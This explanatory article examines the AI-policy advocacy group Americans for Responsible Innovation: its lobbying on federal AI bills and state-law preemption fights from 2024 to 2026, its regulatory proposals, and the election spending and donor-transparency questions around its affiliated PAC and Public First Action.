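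ARI's lobbying is still small compared with that of the companies it wants Congress to regulate. Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026). Together they spent more in three months than Legis1 attributes to ARI in about two years. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

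### The bills of 2024

The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given the US AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in law. The institute tests advanced models and develops standards. The Biden administration had created it without legislation, so a later president could have closed it. ARI backed the bill, but so did much of the industry. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* quotes a letter in which a coalition warned that the country "risks ceding leadership" without such a body. SIIA, a software trade association, endorsed the bill when the committee approved it. Congress adjourned without passing it.

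The CREATE AI Act also failed to become law. It would have made permanent the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students computing power and data that otherwise only large companies can afford. ARI supported this bill too, though TechNet, a lobby for technology executives, led a coalition letter urging the House to pass it.

Both ideas carried over into the next Congress. In February 2026, Sen. Young's office (2026) published Carson's endorsement of a new Future of AI Innovation Act. A separate bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, would write into law both the research resource and the safety institute, which the Trump administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Americans for Responsible Innovation responded that the next step should be mandatory testing, "not preemption".

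ARI had a clearer success with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. ARI lobbied for the bill, whose lead sponsors were Klobuchar, Calidas's former boss, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. Melania Trump also campaigned for it, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025. With that much support, it would very likely have become law without ARI.

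### The fight over state AI laws in 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI, including those already passed. The National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter from a coalition of advocacy groups, called the provision "sweeping" and pointed to state protections in hiring, housing, healthcare and policing.

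The House passed the bill. Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, but under the Byrd rule, senators can strike provisions that have little to do with the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. A state could then have kept its AI laws only by giving up the funding.

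ARI's campaign relied heavily on people Republican senators might listen to. It launched a website of statements against the moratorium by national figures, held a press conference with state lawmakers and helped lead a petition. A letter opposing the moratorium had 260 signatures from state lawmakers in all 50 states: 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. According to the machine-generated Longterm Wiki, ARI co-organised the letter.

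Republican opposition was decisive. On June 27 a group of Republican governors wrote to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, asking him to drop the moratorium (a House hearing record from that September lists the letter). Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

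The vote mattered for the most advanced AI systems as well as for everyday uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) highlighted bills in California, New York and Michigan that would make large developers publish their plans for assessing and managing severe risks. California and New York enacted their bills later that year.

The moratorium's supporters had a serious case. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, told a House committee that a moratorium would give the AI market time to grow and help American companies compete with China. He also said consumers would still be protected, because civil rights, product liability and consumer protection laws already apply to AI. That second argument is more persuasive for a biased hiring tool than for a catastrophe, since the right to sue afterwards is little use if the damage is very large or the developer cannot pay.

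Supporters of preemption tried again within months. In December 2025, Republican leaders considered attaching it to the annual defence bill but gave up. Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity (2026) and other free-market groups asked Congress to temporarily override state AI laws while it worked out a lasting national approach.

### Chip exports and jobs

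ARI also supports limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. In 2025 it promoted the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer their most powerful products to American buyers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. An ARI spokesperson said in September that the bill would "take back some control" over exports to China. Nvidia, which dominates the market, objected that it already served its American customers and that the bill would restrict competition. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December. The same week, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200.

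ARI's work on employment has been less contentious. In September 2025 it organised a letter in which 40 economists asked the federal government to collect better data on how AI affects jobs. It has since supported Indiana Republican Jim Banks's AI Workforce PREPARE Act and a bipartisan bill from Mark Warner and Mike Rounds to create a commission on the future of the economy.

### The renewed fight in 2026

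Carson set out ARI's position on preemption before the Commerce Committee on March 18, 2026, at a hearing on Section 230, the 1996 law that shields internet platforms from liability for most of what their users post. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he said that Congress had meant the law to solve a narrow problem and that the law had ended up "enabling unchecked harms". He concluded that Congress should not override state AI laws before it had federal rules to replace them.

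On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a version that did include federal rules. Their discussion draft covered transparency, audits and preemption, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, while still letting them regulate how people and businesses use those models.

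ARI argued that this division would not work. Developers choose the training data and safety techniques, so they are often the only people who can fix a dangerous or biased model. In *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), ARI warned that the draft could therefore nullify many state laws that seem to concern only the use of AI. For example, a state might require chatbots to be safe for children. If a chatbot could meet that standard only through retraining, its developer could argue in court that the state was regulating development.

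The campaign concentrated on Trahan. MacKenzie reports in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* that ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts and that its coalition, which included Public Citizen and Encode, gathered thousands of petitions from voters there. ARI also hosted a press conference where the law professor Zephyr Teachout called the draft "an incredibly broad preemption regime", as quoted in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states, led by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican, then signed a letter against the draft.

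In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to adopt safety frameworks and undergo independent evaluation, and would let the government halt a model's deployment. Obernolte's office presented the bill as a single national standard for catastrophic risk that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page shows that the bill was still in committee in September.

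ARI welcomed some of the changes but wanted more. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that preemption would start immediately, while the private auditors meant to check the companies would take years to establish. The preemption also had no end date, whereas the June draft's would have lapsed after three years. Carson thought loose drafting might extend preemption to laws protecting patients and consumers, and questioned whether companies with a strong incentive to release risky models should decide for themselves if the benefits justify releasing them.

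Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, defended the bill. It pointed out that states would lose authority only over auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, and would generally keep their power over how people use AI.

### What does ARI want instead?

In May 2026 ARI proposed requiring AI labs to pass a safety review before they can win federal contracts. This would use the government's power as a customer, which is legally and politically easier than regulating every developer. But a lab could avoid the review by giving up government work, and agencies might have to wait longer for the best models. Small companies would also find a demanding review harder to afford, unless it applied only to the most capable systems.

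ARI published a fuller plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), in August. The plan would apply only to a handful of well-funded frontier developers and would give the government regular, confidential information about how far they have automated their own AI research. A company that met the federal rules would automatically satisfy any state requirement that was no stricter, but states could set stricter requirements. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

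This would remove duplicate paperwork but would not fully address the industry's complaint. TechNet wants national rules that avoid "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation", and under ARI's plan a developer might still face different, stricter rules in several states. In practice a company would probably train one model to satisfy the strictest large state, which would give California a lot of influence over national policy. ARI accepts this drawback because it doubts that Congress will keep its own rules up to date. Anyone who expects Congress to act promptly, or states to legislate badly, has reason to prefer a single standard.

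By December the main proposals in Congress had moved towards ARI's view. That month, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported that three major bills would let the government block dangerous models and that none would override stronger state laws. One of the three was Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. It therefore seems to meet ARI's main objection to the July version, though it sets no binding federal safety standards.

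ARI's position on the other two is less clear. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Carson had suggested that Congress consider taking that decision away from the labs. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain harms their models cause. It goes well beyond the August blueprint, which emphasized confidential reporting. But ARI has supported strong measures before. In *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, it praised a bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would bar developers from deploying advanced models until they had given the Energy Department the information it required.

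### How much credit does ARI deserve?

ARI endorsed most of the bills described here but did not lead the push for them. It organised the economists' letter, the website of statements against the moratorium and the advertisements in Massachusetts, and it co-led the petitions. Most of these efforts aimed to change lawmakers' minds about preemption, so ARI's influence is most plausible there.

The 99–1 vote is a poor measure of that influence. Many senators had been willing to accept some form of moratorium until Blackburn's deal with Cruz collapsed, and after that they had little reason to vote for a losing provision. The important decisions were those of Blackburn and the few other Republicans who had resisted. Governors, child safety groups and the music industry all had more obvious influence over them than ARI, which had launched publicly only sixteen months earlier. ARI may have helped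 by showing that Republican state lawmakers shared their concerns, but the moratorium might well have failed anyway.

The 2026 campaign is somewhat better evidence of ARI's influence. It put pressure on one sponsor, Trahan, in her own state, and her later bills dropped much of what ARI had opposed. But Carson himself credited "public interest groups" with the first round of changes, and Trahan was also under pressure from others. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) rejected the draft on the day it came out, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from labour and industry as well. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, considered the draft the best federal framework so far but thought its preemption made it harmful overall. ARI probably contributed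 to these changes, but nobody outside Trahan's office can say how much.

### ARI PAC and Public First Action

Carson is involved in election spending through two other organisations, which are subject to different campaign finance rules. One of them, ARI PAC, is ARI's own political action committee. It raises limited donations from individuals and gives to candidates. It reported receiving $162,500 between January and June 3, 2026, and giving $107,000 to candidates and other committees. The recipients included the Oregon Democrat Suzanne Bonamici and the Ohio Republican Jon Husted, who received $1,000 each. Donations of this size won't decide elections, but they may help ARI's lobbyists get meetings.

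Public First Action operates on a much larger scale. Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, formed it in 2025 to counter Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $140 million from backers such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give to candidates.) Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) like ARI, but it has three affiliated super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. By October 2026, Public First Action and its super PACs had spent about $24 million on the year's elections, more than half of it supporting Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had sponsored the state's AI safety law.

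Unlike ARI, Public First Action takes money from AI companies. Anthropic, a major AI developer and its largest known donor, gave it $20 million in February 2026 on the condition that it not use the money to influence federal elections. There is no evidence that any of this money reached ARI, but ARI's ban on corporate donations is less reassuring when its president also runs a group that has similar policy aims and accepts such donations.

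Critics have focused on Public First Action's anonymous donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that the group had passed at least $5.5 million from these donors to its super PACs, which would have had to name them if they had given directly. The article found this ironic for a group that demands transparency from AI companies. It also noted that Leading the Future's super PAC named all its donors, although it also funds a nonprofit that does not.

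Public First Action declined, as a general policy, to comment on its donors. Its spokesperson said it was promoting the public's demand for AI safeguards in an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had openly given $500,000 to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is legal and common, but voters cannot tell who paid for some of the advertising.
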